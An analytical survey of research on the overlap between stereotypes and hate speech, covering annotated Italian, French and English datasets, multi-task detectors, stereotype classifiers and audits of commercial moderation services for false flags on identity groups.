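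The first and third of these types can be very hard to tell apart. The 2018 guidelines also grade hateful tweets by intensity, and the lowest grade includes stereotype-based judgements that don't incite anyone to act. In one example, the writer says that migrants only know how to show off their laziness and that people are fed up. Only "people are fed up" seems to explain why this tweet is hateful and the one about sponging off Italians is not. In an early round of annotation, kappa was 0.54 for hate speech, 0.37 for offensiveness and somewhere in between for stereotypes. Sanguinetti and colleagues (2018) then revised the guidelines.

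### The overlap in tweets and headlines

Francesconi, Bosco and colleagues (2019), in *Error Analysis in a Hate Speech Detection Task*, give the share of each combination in 1,000 of these tweets, which had served as the test set for an earlier competition in 2018. Frenda and colleagues (2022), in *Killing me softly*, studied an enlarged version of the HaSpeeDe 2 collection and measured the association between the labels with Yule's Q:

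$$Q = \frac{ad - bc}{ad + bc}$$

Here a is the number of texts with both labels, b the number that are hateful only, c the number with a stereotype only, and d the number with neither. Q is 0 if the labels are unrelated and 1 if b or c is 0. It is 0.66 for the 1,000 tweets. Frenda and colleagues report 0.80 for all the tweets and 0.96 for the headlines. These values and the total for each label give the approximate size of all four groups, from which the last two columns of this table can be calculated.

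| | 1,000 tweets | All 9,524 tweets (calculated) | 500 headlines (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with a stereotype | 20.7% | 28% | 30% |
| Hateful only | 11.6% | 10% | 7% |
| Stereotype only | 18.0% | 15% | 5% |
| Neither | 49.7% | 47% | 58% |
| Share of hateful texts that contain a stereotype | 64% | 74% | 82% |
| Share of texts with a stereotype that are hateful | 53% | 66% | 85% |

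Hate speech and stereotype labels coincided in 20.7% of the 1,000 tweets, well above the figure of about 12.5% expected if the labels were unrelated. But nearly half of the tweets with a stereotype were not hateful, and over a third of the hateful tweets contained no stereotype.

How the team collected tweets may have raised the overlap. After a first round of annotation, they searched for words that were especially common in the hateful tweets, including the Italian for "invasion", "enough" and "out". A search for "invasion" is likely to return tweets that both attack migrants and portray them as invaders. The overlap could therefore be smaller among ordinary tweets about immigrants.

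The counts also provide little information about flattering stereotypes. Francesconi and colleagues describe the label as marking "negative beliefs about the targeted group", although the HaSpeeDe 2 definition refers to typical beliefs of any kind. If annotators looked mainly for negative beliefs, they would have missed many of the stereotypes least likely to be hateful. A corpus that included all stereotypes like "Asian people are good at math" would probably have a larger stereotype-only group.

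The near-perfect overlap in headlines is surprising, since one might expect newspapers to print stereotypes without open hatred. Frenda and colleagues conclude that abuse in less explicit texts consists mainly of negative stereotypes. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if annotators found no insults or threats and took the stereotype as evidence of hate. The annotation process may also have contributed. The headlines were labelled for both categories in a master's thesis project, whereas for the newer tweets, crowd workers labelled hate and the organisers labelled stereotypes, so one judgement was less likely to influence the other.

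### Scores for the two tasks

Fourteen teams entered the hate speech task and six entered the stereotype task. The organisers ranked them by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the positive and negative classes. They also provided a baseline classifier that used only words and short strings of letters.

| Task | Best score on tweets | Baseline on tweets | Best score on headlines | Baseline on headlines |
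|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.8088 | 0.7212 | 0.7744 | 0.6210 |
| Stereotypes | 0.7719 | 0.7149 | 0.7203 | 0.6688 |

The best teams improved on the baseline by more for hate speech than for stereotypes. This doesn't prove that stereotypes are harder to detect, because fewer teams attempted that task and most of them put little work into it. According to Sanguinetti and colleagues (2020), most teams that entered both tasks built a hate speech detector and then adapted it to stereotypes. *TheNorth @ HaSpeeDe 2* (Lavergne, Saini and colleagues, 2020) describes the system with the best tweet scores in both tasks. Its winning hate speech entry was trained on both hate speech and stereotype labels.

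As expected, adapted hate detectors missed stereotypes more often in texts that weren't hateful. Among tweets with a stereotype, the three best entries all missed 21% of the non-hateful ones but only 5% of the hateful ones. The gap was smaller for headlines, at 35% and 28%, but by the calculation above, only about 27 headlines contained a stereotype without being hateful, so the 35% represents about ten headlines. The entries also tended to label hateful tweets as containing stereotypes when they had none.

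### Hateful tweets about Roma

By majority vote, the five best hate speech classifiers from the 2018 competition wrongly flagged about 16% of the non-hateful tweets that contained a stereotype and 10% of those that did not. (These are the full rates; the published ones are halved so that all outcomes add up to 100%.) The difference is modest, but in the direction one would expect if the classifiers partly confused stereotypes with hate.

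The group a tweet was about made a much bigger difference:

| Tweets about | Share that were hateful | Hateful tweets missed | Non-hateful tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 52% | 16% | 22% |
| Immigrants | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| Roma | 16% | 62% | 2% |

When tweets about a group were more often hateful, the classifiers flagged more harmless tweets about that group and missed fewer attacks on it. This would happen if they had learned to associate the groups' names with different amounts of hate, as early classifiers did with "gay". But three groups are too few to establish the cause, and the tweets also differed in wording.

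Francesconi and colleagues suggest that hate against Roma was subtler and relied more on stereotypes, whereas hate against Muslims was very explicit. The classifiers missed one tweet in which the writer responded to news that a shepherd had blinded a Roma child, whose ball had hit a sheep, by saying only that the man had defended his property. But the classifiers missed about 30% of hateful tweets with a stereotype and about the same share of those without one, so stereotypes alone did not make hate harder to detect. The lack of openly hostile words may have mattered more.

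### Datasets that decide the question in advance

Two well-known English datasets handle stereotypes in ways that rule out the same four-way count. In *Social Bias Frames* (2020), Sap, Gabriel and colleagues had annotators write out in plain words the stereotype that a post implies. For a joke that relies on a prejudice, this gives a classifier a short statement of the prejudice as well as the joke itself. But the annotators judged whether posts were offensive, which is broader than hate speech, so their labels can't show how many of the stereotypes were hateful.

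The stereotypes in that dataset also come from a selection of posts skewed toward hostility. Its sources include deliberately offensive Reddit forums, the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and the Twitter datasets of Waseem and Hovy, Davidson and colleagues, and Founta and colleagues. A post praising Asian students on an ordinary forum would be unlikely to appear in it.

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) makes stereotypes a class of implicit hate, so every text in that class is hateful by definition and the stereotype-only group is empty. This scheme is useful for studying how people express hate without slurs. However, the dataset is not evidence that stereotypes are always hateful, because annotators had no way to label a stereotype as not hateful.

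### The 974 flagged stereotypes in SoFA

Marchiori Manerba, Stańczak and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bias Probing*, ran a hate speech classifier on stereotypes from the Social Bias Frames data. They were building SoFA, a test of language models that attaches the same stereotype to many groups, so they removed the group from each statement, leaving fragments such as "are all terrorists" and "stir up drama". They also discarded ungrammatical and improbable statements, after which 11,349 remained.

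The classifier was a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained to recognise online hate. At a threshold of 0.5, it labelled 974 of the statements (8.6%) as hate speech and the other 10,375 as non-hateful.

One explanation is that stereotypes differ from hate speech. "Stir up drama" is an unkind generalisation, but few people would call it hate speech, even with "women" in front of it. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues say they expected this result because stereotypes are more complex and most of the statements lack evident features of hate speech. They suggest that harmfulness would be a better measure for such statements.

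The other explanation is that many of the statements are hateful and the classifier missed them. Annotators had written them in plain language, without the slurs and insults that classifiers detect most easily. Such failures do happen. Lavergne and colleagues report that one of their models, trained on tweets, missed 117 of the 181 HaSpeeDe 2 headlines that annotators had labelled hateful (65%). By the calculation above, about four-fifths of the hateful headlines contained a stereotype. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues acknowledge that hate speech can be implicit and that they had no human labels to check the classifier against.

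The missing group names make the result even harder to interpret. "Are all terrorists" lacks the target that an attack needs to be hate speech. A classifier could correctly flag "Muslims are all terrorists" without flagging the fragment. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a failure to recognise implicit hate from a reasonable response to an incomplete sentence.

Researchers could decide between these explanations by collecting human labels. They would put the original group back into each statement, draw random samples from the flagged and unflagged ones, and ask several annotators to apply a written definition of hate speech without seeing the classifier's output. If all 974 flags were correct and the annotators called 5% of the unflagged statements hateful, the classifier would have missed about 520 and caught 65% of the hateful statements, which would support the view that the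 concepts differ. If they instead called 60% of the unflagged statements hateful, it would have missed about 6,200 and caught only 14%, which would show that it overlooks most hate of this kind.

Annotators should also label the original posts separately. A post may be hateful because of a slur or threat that a summary of its stereotype leaves out, so the post's label would be wrong for the summary. A joke could also soften a brutal belief, making the summary hateful when the post is not.

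### Stereotype scores for hateful comments

Liu (2024), in *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language*, measured how stereotypical hateful comments are. Liu first had annotators compare 2,976 sentences from two datasets that researchers use to test language models for stereotypes. Annotators saw four sentences at a time and chose the most and the least stereotypical. Liu combined their choices into a score from −1 to 1 for each sentence. Rankings from two annotators correlated at 0.90, so they largely agreed on the order.

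Liu then trained three language models to predict the scores and applied them to ETHOS, a collection of 998 comments from YouTube and Reddit labelled as hateful or not. All three models gave the hateful comments higher stereotype scores. Among hateful comments, those about race scored highest and those about disability lowest.

The models' scores may partly reflect identity terms. Training sentences about race and religion had higher average scores than those about gender and professions, so a model could learn to raise the score whenever a sentence named a race. This could widen the difference between hateful and harmless comments, because hateful comments usually name a group and many harmless YouTube comments don't. Comparing hateful comments with harmless ones about the same groups would show how much of the difference remains. The low scores for disability are even less reliable, because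 the training sentences covered only race, religion, gender and profession.

Even if hateful comments are more stereotypical, this would not conflict with the SoFA result, because Liu looked for stereotypes in hate speech and Marchiori Manerba and colleagues did the reverse. The 1,000 Italian tweets show how both results can be true. Stereotypes appeared in 64% of the hateful tweets and only 27% of the others, yet 47% of the tweets with a stereotype were not hateful. A high stereotype score can therefore suggest hate speech without being a good reason to flag a post.

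### Stereotypes that annotators have to infer

These counts depend on annotators noticing stereotypes, which is difficult when the stereotypes are unstated. In DETESTS-Dis, a Spanish-language competition on stereotypes about immigrants, systems have to detect whether a text contains a stereotype and then classify it as explicit or implicit. "Immigrants have more rights than us" is explicit, while "We will end up being a minority in our own country" is implicit because the reader has to infer a belief about immigrants from a statement about "us". Writers can also imply stereotypes through irony, metaphor or a story about a few members of a group.

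One annotator may see the second sentence as a stereotype of immigrants as invaders, and another may see it as a prediction about population. The organisers of DETESTS-Dis expect such contradictory labels and don't assume that every text has one correct answer. Systems in the first task must account for the full distribution of labels. For example, if two of three annotators saw a stereotype, a system would ideally report a probability of about 67%.

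The follow-up question about implicitness keeps less of the disagreement between annotators, because the organisers select its texts using a single label from the first task. A majority label would exclude texts in which only a minority of annotators noticed a stereotype, and these could include some of the most subtle cases.

Missed stereotypes would also distort a four-way count. The tweet about sinking rescue ships was counted as hateful only, but it arguably stereotypes migrants as a threat. If the annotators of HaSpeeDe 2 overlooked many implicit stereotypes in hateful tweets, the true overlap is larger than the table shows. The stereotype-only group is too small if they overlooked them mainly in non-hateful tweets.

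Audits that find posts by searching for identity terms also miss sentences that name no minority group, such as "We will end up being a minority in our own country".

### Component, warning sign or separate phenomenon

Researchers disagree about how stereotypes and hate speech are related, partly because they define the terms differently. Warner and Hirschberg (2012) treated the use of stereotypes as implying hateful content, according to Sanguinetti and colleagues (2018). *Latent Hatred* also treats stereotypes as a form of hate speech. The argument for this is that calmly calling a group criminal or inferior can do as much harm as using a slur, and a classifier that looks only for insults will miss it.

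The argument against treating every stereotype as hate speech is that the term would then cover much of ordinary conversation, including statements like "Asian people are good at math" or "Older employees struggle with technology". If a site applied this rule to the 1,000 Italian tweets, the share labeled hateful would rise from 32% to 50%, although that increase doesn't settle where the boundary of hate speech should be.

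Cignarella and colleagues describe stereotypes as the foundation of hate speech and hope that detecting them can provide an early warning. The labels can neither support nor refute this causal claim. A writer may hate a group because of a stereotype and never mention it, so hateful tweets without a stereotype are consistent with the claim. Where the labels overlap, they don't show whether the stereotype or the hate came first. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow the same people or communities and check whether those who post stereotypes later post more hate than similar users who don't.

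Of the 1,000 tweets in the sample, 387 contained a stereotype. A warning about 207 of these would come too late because they were already hateful, so an early warning system would depend on the other 180, which were not. The best HaSpeeDe 2 entries missed stereotypes far more often in non-hateful tweets than in hateful ones.

Sanguinetti and colleagues (2020) call hate speech and stereotypes "orthogonal dimensions" of abusive language that need not occur together. The labels are correlated, so they are not orthogonal in the usual statistical sense. The organisers mean that annotators should judge each one separately, and the four-way count supports this, since each label occurs without the other in at least a tenth of the tweets. Cignarella, Sanguinetti and colleagues take the same approach in *QUEEREOTYPES*, an Italian corpus of posts about LGBTQIA+ people. The whole corpus is labelled for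 stereotypes, and one part is also labelled for hate speech.

Separate labels are also more practical for a site that may change its rules. The site can combine the labels if it decides to ban stereotypes along with hate speech. If annotators used only one label for both, someone would have to read the posts again to find out which ones were hate speech.

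## Training one detector with the other's labels

Researchers who have labels for both hate speech and stereotypes can train one model to predict both, which is called multi-task learning. A shared part of the model turns each post into a list of numbers. Two small output layers then read those numbers, one to predict whether the post is hateful and the other to predict whether it contains a stereotype. Training reduces a weighted sum of the two errors:

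$$L = w_H L_H + w_S L_S$$

Here L_H is the error on the hate speech labels, L_S is the error on the stereotype labels, and the w's are their weights. Training uses both errors to adjust the shared part, so anything it learns for one label is available for the other.

Training on stereotype labels could help a hate speech detector catch attacks that contain no slurs. If the model has learned from those labels that people often call migrants lazy, it may more easily detect hostility in a calmly worded post about lazy migrants. But joint training could also strengthen a bad shortcut. If "Muslim" is common in both the hateful texts and the stereotypes, both tasks push the model to treat the word itself as evidence of hate or stereotyping. The outcome probably depends on how many of the harmless examples also mention Muslims.

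### Joint training on Italian tweets

Lavergne and colleagues entered HaSpeeDe 2 with two versions of the same Italian language model, one trained separately for each task and the other trained on both tasks together. The table gives their macro F1 scores.

| Task | Tweets, separate | Tweets, joint | Headlines, separate | Headlines, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.790 | 0.809 | 0.671 | 0.660 |
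| Stereotypes | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.685 | 0.647 |

Joint training helped only with hate speech in tweets. There, Lavergne and colleagues found that the joint model wrongly flagged 31 fewer of the roughly 640 non-hateful tweets but missed 8 more hateful ones. Only 3 of those 31 tweets contained a stereotype. Since the collection is about immigrants, Muslims and Roma, most of the other 28 were probably harmless mentions of one of those groups.

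Lavergne and colleagues suggest that the joint model learned not to flag tweets with no sign of a stereotype, because these are less likely to be hateful. But the joint model also flagged fewer tweets overall. Raising the separate model's threshold might have had a similar effect, which they didn't test.

### Gender stereotypes and sexism in French

In the Italian data, every tweet had both labels. *Be nice to your wife! The restaurants are closed* (Chiril, Benamara and Moriceau, 2021) instead used two separate collections of French tweets. One had 11,834 tweets, 34% of them labelled sexist. The other had 9,282 tweets, 8.5% of them labelled as containing a gender stereotype about appearance, behaviour or activities. The stereotype label included tweets that rejected the stereotype, such as one saying that the days of "football is not for girls" were over.

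They tried eight ways of adding stereotype information to a sexism detector. Some added the output of a stereotype detector to each tweet as a tag. Others trained the detector on both tasks, mostly with AngryBERT, an existing design for joint training on unbalanced data. Some versions also replaced specific words with broader categories.

| Sexism detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
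| No stereotype information | 0.865 | 0.787 | 0.824 |
| Tag: stereotype or not | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.776 |
| Tag: type of stereotype | 0.835 | 0.761 | 0.796 |
| Joint training, Lavergne and colleagues' design | 0.803 | 0.749 | 0.775 |
| AngryBERT, basic version | 0.725 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| AngryBERT, words replaced in stereotype data, yes-or-no labels | 0.730 | 0.728 | 0.729 |
| AngryBERT, words replaced in stereotype data, labels for type | 0.733 | 0.737 | 0.735 |
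| AngryBERT, words replaced in sexism data, yes-or-no labels | 0.836 | 0.813 | 0.824 |
| AngryBERT, words replaced in sexism data, labels for type | 0.839 | 0.816 | 0.827 |

Chiril and colleagues conclude that sexism detection can definitely benefit from stereotype detection, but the table only weakly supports this. Six of the eight versions did worse than the detector with no stereotype information, one matched it, and the best beat it by 0.003. That difference was statistically significant, but replacing words in the sexism data accounts for most of the best version's lead over basic AngryBERT. The best version also had higher recall and lower precision than the original detector, which suggests that it caught more sexist tweets but also wrongly flagged more tweets.

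Confusion with stereotypes explains few of the remaining errors. Only 4% of the harmless tweets that the sexism detector flagged contained a gender stereotype, whereas 57% contained a hashtag usually used to discuss sexism. One flagged tweet was a complaint about odd ingredients in pastry with the hashtag #BalanceTonPorc, the French counterpart of #MeToo. The detector had apparently learned to use the hashtags as a shortcut, much as earlier classifiers did with the word "football".

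### Borrowing hate speech data to find stereotypes

Labelled examples of stereotypes are scarce, so *Reinforcement Guided Multi-Task Learning Framework for Low-Resource Stereotype Detection* (Pujari, Oveson and colleagues, 2022) uses data on hate speech, toxicity, offensive language and misogyny to improve a stereotype detector. These categories only partly overlap with stereotypes, so some of the borrowed data could mislead the model. For example, "Burn in hell" can help it learn about abuse but not about stereotypes of Asians.

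A second, smaller model therefore accepts or rejects each borrowed example. After each batch, the detector trains on the accepted examples and is tested on the target task. The smaller model's reward depends on the detector's F1 score, so it gradually learns which examples help.

The table shows the best macro F1 score from four language models, on a scale of 0 to 100. The hand-labelled set has 2,221 examples, and the larger set has 23,900.

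| Training | Hand-labelled stereotypes | Larger stereotype set | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 61.4 | 65.7 | 68.9 |
| Joint | 65.0 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| Joint, with selected examples | 67.9 | 74.2 | 72.1 |

The gains on the hand-labelled set are more convincing, because a classifier could partly separate the larger set's harmless examples from its stereotypes by writing style. The harmless examples all came from AskHistorians, a Reddit forum with carefully written answers, while the stereotypes came from sentences crowd workers had written for other datasets.

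Pujari and colleagues also paired the tasks one at a time, using a single language model, BERT-base. On the hand-labelled stereotypes, it scored 61.4 without added data. Adding hate speech data raised this to 63.8 and offensive language data to 63.7, but misogyny data lowered it to 59.9. Adding the larger stereotype set lowered it to 56.1, so data from a task with the same name doesn't necessarily help. For hate speech detection, adding the larger stereotype set raised BERT-base's score from 66.5 to 71.1.

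### Bias, stereotypes and a test with sentiment

*Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya, 2025) uses bias as the second label, meaning unfair discrimination for or against a person or group. Bias is broader than hate speech and covers favourable treatment, as in "We should hire him as a software engineer because he is from India". The paper's dataset, StereoBias, has 5,012 sentences that three annotators labelled for both bias and stereotypes.

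Five of six language models detected bias better after joint training. The best, RoBERTa-large, rose from 0.741 to 0.774 in macro F1. Stereotype detection improved for three models and got worse for the other three.

Joint training can help simply because the model sees more data, even if the tasks are barely related. Tomar and colleagues therefore compared two helper tasks, stereotype detection and sentiment analysis, which labels sentences as positive or negative. They used ToxicBias, a dataset of biased comments that contains a lot of hate speech.

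| Model | Bias alone | Bias and sentiment | Bias and stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| ALBERT | 0.554 | 0.596 | 0.610 |
| BERT | 0.581 | 0.622 | 0.641 |

Stereotype labels helped all three models more than sentiment labels did, which supports the idea that the link between bias and stereotypes matters. But sentiment labels alone produced 45% to 76% of the gain from stereotype labels, so much of the benefit did not depend on learning about stereotypes.

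In examples from the paper, the model trained only on bias wrongly flagged "My friend is Ghanaian. He is good at sports" and a description of a gay man as a master chef who loved hosting dinner parties. The joint model flagged neither, but it missed the bias in "Gay men are vain and obsessed with their appearances", which the bias-only model had detected. These examples were selected, so they can't show how common either change was.

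None of these four studies reported a false positive rate for harmless sentences that name a group. Lavergne and colleagues came closest by counting false flags on tweets about three groups. Chiril and colleagues examined the causes of false flags but gave no rates for particular identity terms. Pujari and colleagues and Tomar and colleagues reported only overall scores, which could rise even if a model flagged more sentences like "I am a gay man".

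### Harmless mentions in stereotype detectors

A stereotype detector is even more likely than a hate speech detector to rely on identity terms as a shortcut, because nearly every stereotype names a group. Suppose a training set has 1,000 stereotypes, all naming a group, and 1,000 ordinary sentences, only 20 of which name one. A rule that flags every sentence with an identity term would be right 99% of the time. But on a site like the forum for gay film fans, where most mentions of the group are harmless, most of its flags would be wrong.

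To learn anything better, the detector needs harmless examples that name the same groups. Pujari and colleagues included sentences such as "There is an Asian family that lives down the street". *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) added Wikipedia facts about groups and false statements that don't generalise, such as a wrong location for an ethnic group's homeland. It also included counter-stereotypes, generalisations that contradict what people expect of a group, such as "Football players are weak". These aren't necessarily harmless, but a detector that can't distinguish them from stereotypes may have learned only to recognise generalisations about groups.

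In a test on a few simple sentences, two earlier public detectors both labelled "Man went to the mosque" and "Not all Muslims are violent" as stereotypes. Both also flagged "Humans eat food", so identity terms weren't their only problem. On the new dataset, StereoDetect, they had F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.50 for stereotypes, compared with 0.90 for a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B model trained on StereoDetect.

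The new detector had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of sentences it was tested on. Its perfect score for sexual orientation also calls for caution, because a model could separate StereoDetect's sentences about LGBTQ+ people by tone and style. The stereotypes are negative, the counter-stereotypes are affirming sentences that GPT-4o wrote by reversing the stereotypes, and the neutral facts come from an encyclopedia. Shejole and Bhattacharyya report no false positive rate for everyday sentences such as "I am a gay man", which resemble none of these.

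Chiril and colleagues found the same weakness in French. Their stereotype detector tended to wrongly flag tweets that contained many words for women along with words common in stereotypes. One such tweet compared loyalty to a football club with having only one mother and loving only one woman. It contained the words "woman", "mother" and "football" but made no claim about what women are like.

Larger models also find too many stereotypes. Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, asked four LLMs whether statements were recognised stereotypes in a particular country. For example, "Mexicans are lazy and don't get far" was recognised in the United States but not in the Netherlands or China. When prompted in English about the United States, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 13% of the statements that weren't recognised there. The three smaller open models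 rejected 13% to 21%.

But every statement in the test is a stereotype somewhere, so these errors aren't false flags on harmless mentions. A model that labels a Chinese stereotype as American is wrong about where people hold the belief, but it might still leave "I am a gay man" unflagged. Spliethöver and colleagues found that the models often gave generic explanations when prompted in English and focused more on the country when prompted in Dutch.

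An LLM can also be told to separate the group from the claim about it. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) prompts the model to identify the words for the group and then extract what the sentence says about it. If the sentence gives no information about the group, the model should answer "not-applicable".

### What StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs were made for

The two earlier detectors that flagged the mosque sentence were trained on data derived from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Researchers built these datasets to test language models for bias, not to train detectors. Crowd workers wrote the sentences in both. StereoSet gives a text with three possible completions, one stereotypical, one counter-stereotypical and one unrelated. CrowS-Pairs matches a stereotypical sentence with a version about another group.

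Blodgett and colleagues examined both datasets in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021). According to Pujari and colleagues, the paper found conceptual flaws, such as including harmless stereotypes or confusing nationality with ethnicity, and practical flaws, such as unnatural sentences and swaps between groups that aren't comparable. One StereoSet item follows "He is an Arab" with "Must be a terrorist" as the stereotype, "Must be a pacifist" as its opposite and "Dog needs walk" as the unrelated sentence.

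These flaws matter more when the sentences become training data. People rarely write sentences like "He is an Arab. Dog needs walk", so a detector learns little from them about ordinary mentions of Arabs. Shejole and Bhattacharyya found further errors in StereoSet, including an item that calls Brahmin a country in the Middle East, probably because its writer confused the Indian social class with Bahrain. Other items treat statements about a place, such as that Afghanistan is a war-torn country, as stereotypes about its people.

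New labels don't necessarily solve this. Tomar and colleagues took the sentences in StereoBias from the same two datasets and had them relabelled because the original labels were unreliable. But the new annotators labelled an item saying that Bengali is known for its tigers and that tigers are violent as both biased and a stereotype. The paper counts this item among the joint model's successes because the model's output matched these labels. A higher score on such items doesn't show that a model is better at recognising stereotypes.

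### Stereotypes with the group swapped

Sentence pairs are more useful for testing how classifiers respond when the group is swapped. In *Socially Responsible Hate Speech Detection*, Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) selected 300 pairs about gender and race from CrowS-Pairs, corrected them by hand and translated them into Brazilian Portuguese. They ran the pairs through ten classifiers, five trained on English tweets and five on Brazilian Instagram comments. The paper calls them hate speech classifiers, but their training labels were for offensive language.

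A classifier counted as biased on a pair if it gave the two sentences different labels. The classifiers did this on 8% of pairs on average, with individual rates from 1% to 16%. One classifier flagged "Gay men care more about fashion than anything else" but not the same sentence about straight men. Neither sentence is hate speech, though the first is a stereotype. The sentence "Yolanda was afraid to call the police because she was an undocumented immigrant" was also flagged, but not the version in which she was a citizen.

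Errors went in the other direction too. In one example, a warning about being robbed in a Mexican neighbourhood was not flagged, but the same warning about a Canadian neighbourhood was. Vargas and colleagues don't report how many of the differences were false flags and how many were missed attacks, so the 8% is not a false positive rate.

The two warnings are also an asymmetric pair in Garg and colleagues' sense, because only the Mexican version draws on a stereotype about crime, so a classifier could reasonably flag that one alone. A program that flagged nothing would pass every pair. The lowest rate, 1% in both languages, came from a classifier that looked only for words on a list of offensive expressions. Swapping "gay" for "straight" usually can't affect such a classifier unless one of those words is on its list. On ordinary English tweets, the word-list classifier had an F1 score of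 0.72, compared with 0.78 for BERT.

### Trained on one sentence pattern

A dataset can be too narrow even if both its hateful and harmless examples mention identity groups. Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer built such a dataset in 2022 by searching for tweets in which gay people, lesbians, Jews, Muslims or women were the subject of a negative verb, as in "Muslims bungle everything". Annotators labelled 57% of the tweets as hateful. The other 43% had the same structure, so a classifier couldn't use the presence of an identity term to identify the hateful ones.

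In *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) trained three simple classifiers on this dataset and tested them on tweets with no fixed sentence pattern. They chose tweets that earlier annotators had marked as implicitly abusive and added their own labels. About half were aimed at an identity group. The table gives macro F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

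| Classifier | Same sentence pattern | Freer tweets | Freer tweets, hate against the original groups | Freer tweets, after adding some to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 53.2 | 58.3 | 64.5 |
| Random forest | 70.6 | 51.3 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 58.6 | 65.3 | 71.4 |

The scores fell by 15 to 21 points, and two of the classifiers did little better than chance on the freer tweets. New target groups explain only part of the drop, because the scores stayed low when the hateful tweets were limited to the original groups.

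Parent and colleagues also considered whether the other half of the test was unusually difficult, because most of its tweets were abusive in some other way. When they replaced those tweets with ones that earlier annotators had called non-abusive, two classifiers did even worse, and naive Bayes improved by only about one point.

Parent and colleagues attribute the loss to the sentence pattern. Adding freer tweets to the training data restored much of the performance, but this would also correct for differences in topic or in how the annotators defined abuse, so it doesn't isolate the pattern as the cause. Researchers could isolate it by rewriting the same statements in different sentence patterns and keeping their labels unchanged. Parent and colleagues reported only overall scores for each test, which don't show whether the classifiers flagged more harmless mentions of a group or missed more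 attacks.

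## Audits of moderation systems in use

Researchers can inspect and retrain their own detectors, but usually not the ones that websites and AI companies use. An outside auditor has to send texts to such a system and study its output. To compare the system's false positive rates across groups, the auditor needs texts about each group, labeled by people under a written policy. The auditor should also record the date and the model's version, because the company may replace the model at any time.

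Many services return only a score, so an auditor can calculate error rates for every threshold but can't tell which one a particular site uses. This doesn't matter when no threshold would work well for the task. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of incivility. No threshold gave an F1 above 0.33.

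An audit without access to the training data can show that a system treats groups differently, but not why. If a service flags too many harmless tweets in African American English, the reason could be who labelled the data, what instructions they had or which tweets they saw. Each cause would need a different remedy, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell them apart for Perspective, because Jigsaw never documented its annotators.

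The effects of moderation systems on users are hard to measure. A platform may combine a classifier's score with user reports, an author's history and human review, so a high score doesn't always lead to a removal. Posts that a platform wrongly removed are missing from its public site, so researchers would need its removal records to find them. According to Hartmann and colleagues, platforms have restricted researchers' access to data since 2024.

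Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, ran tweets through Perspective and found that some drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white supremacists. Drag queens often use mock insults and reclaimed slurs with each other, which a classifier that sees one tweet at a time can mistake for abuse. But average scores don't measure how often Perspective wrongly flags tweets, and a white supremacist who writes politely may deserve a low score for rudeness. The comparison is stronger evidence against using toxicity scores to find hate speech than of how often Perspective makes mistakes.

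### Five services and nine groups

Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, compared five services on about 575,000 texts. They tested OpenAI's moderation service, a Google tool that sorts text into categories, Meta's Llama Guard 2, Perspective and Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic LLM that the team instructed to act as a moderator. All five versions are now old, so the results describe moderation in 2024.

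Most of the texts were comments and tweets from existing datasets. The team added summaries of films and television episodes, because AI companies also use moderation services to block text their models generate. They sorted the texts into nine groups: men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians, followers of other religions, straight people, LGBT people and disabled people.

For services that return a flag, the audit divided each group's false positive rate by the rate for all texts:

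$$\text{Suppression}_i = \frac{FPR_i}{FPR}$$

A value of 2 means the service wrongly flags harmless texts about group i twice as often as harmless texts in general. The overall false positive rate was 19% for OpenAI, 20% for Llama Guard and 30% for Claude. For services that return scores, the audit divided the median score of a group's harmless texts by the median for all harmless texts. This second ratio can be high even when no harmless texts are flagged. For example, a group median of 0.04 and an overall median of 0.02 give a ratio of 2, but hardly any site would set its threshold that low.

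The table shows the group with the highest ratio for each service.

| Service | Based on | Comments and tweets | AI-related texts and plot summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Scores | LGBT people, 1.58 | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 |
| Google | Scores | Non-Christian religions, 1.21 | Non-Christian religions, 3.50 |
| OpenAI | Scores | Non-Christian religions, 3.37 | Women, 2.16 |
| OpenAI | Flags | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 6.44 |
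| Llama Guard 2 | Flags | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 1.79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Flags | White people, 1.97 | Men, 3.10 |

Texts about non-Christian religions had high ratios across most services. On comments and tweets, texts about the more marginalised group in each pair generally did worse, except that texts about white people did worse than texts about non-white people. Anigboro and colleagues also used regression models to account for a text's length, its source and whether it contained a slur or slang term for a group. Texts about most groups were still more likely to be wrongly flagged or to receive higher scores, with texts about Christians and straight people the main exceptions.

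Some of the largest ratios, such as the 6.44 for men, probably have little to do with identity terms. More than half of the AI-related texts about men came from an OpenAI dataset in which the team identified groups by keyword search. The keywords for men included vulgar insults such as "prick" and "motherfucker", so the search picked out rude texts as well as texts about men. Unlike the regression, the ratio does not account for such words.

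Google's 3.50 has a different problem. The tool's categories include "religion and belief", health and politics, and the audit used each text's highest score across all categories. A harmless text about Buddhism could therefore get a high score because the tool correctly classified its topic.

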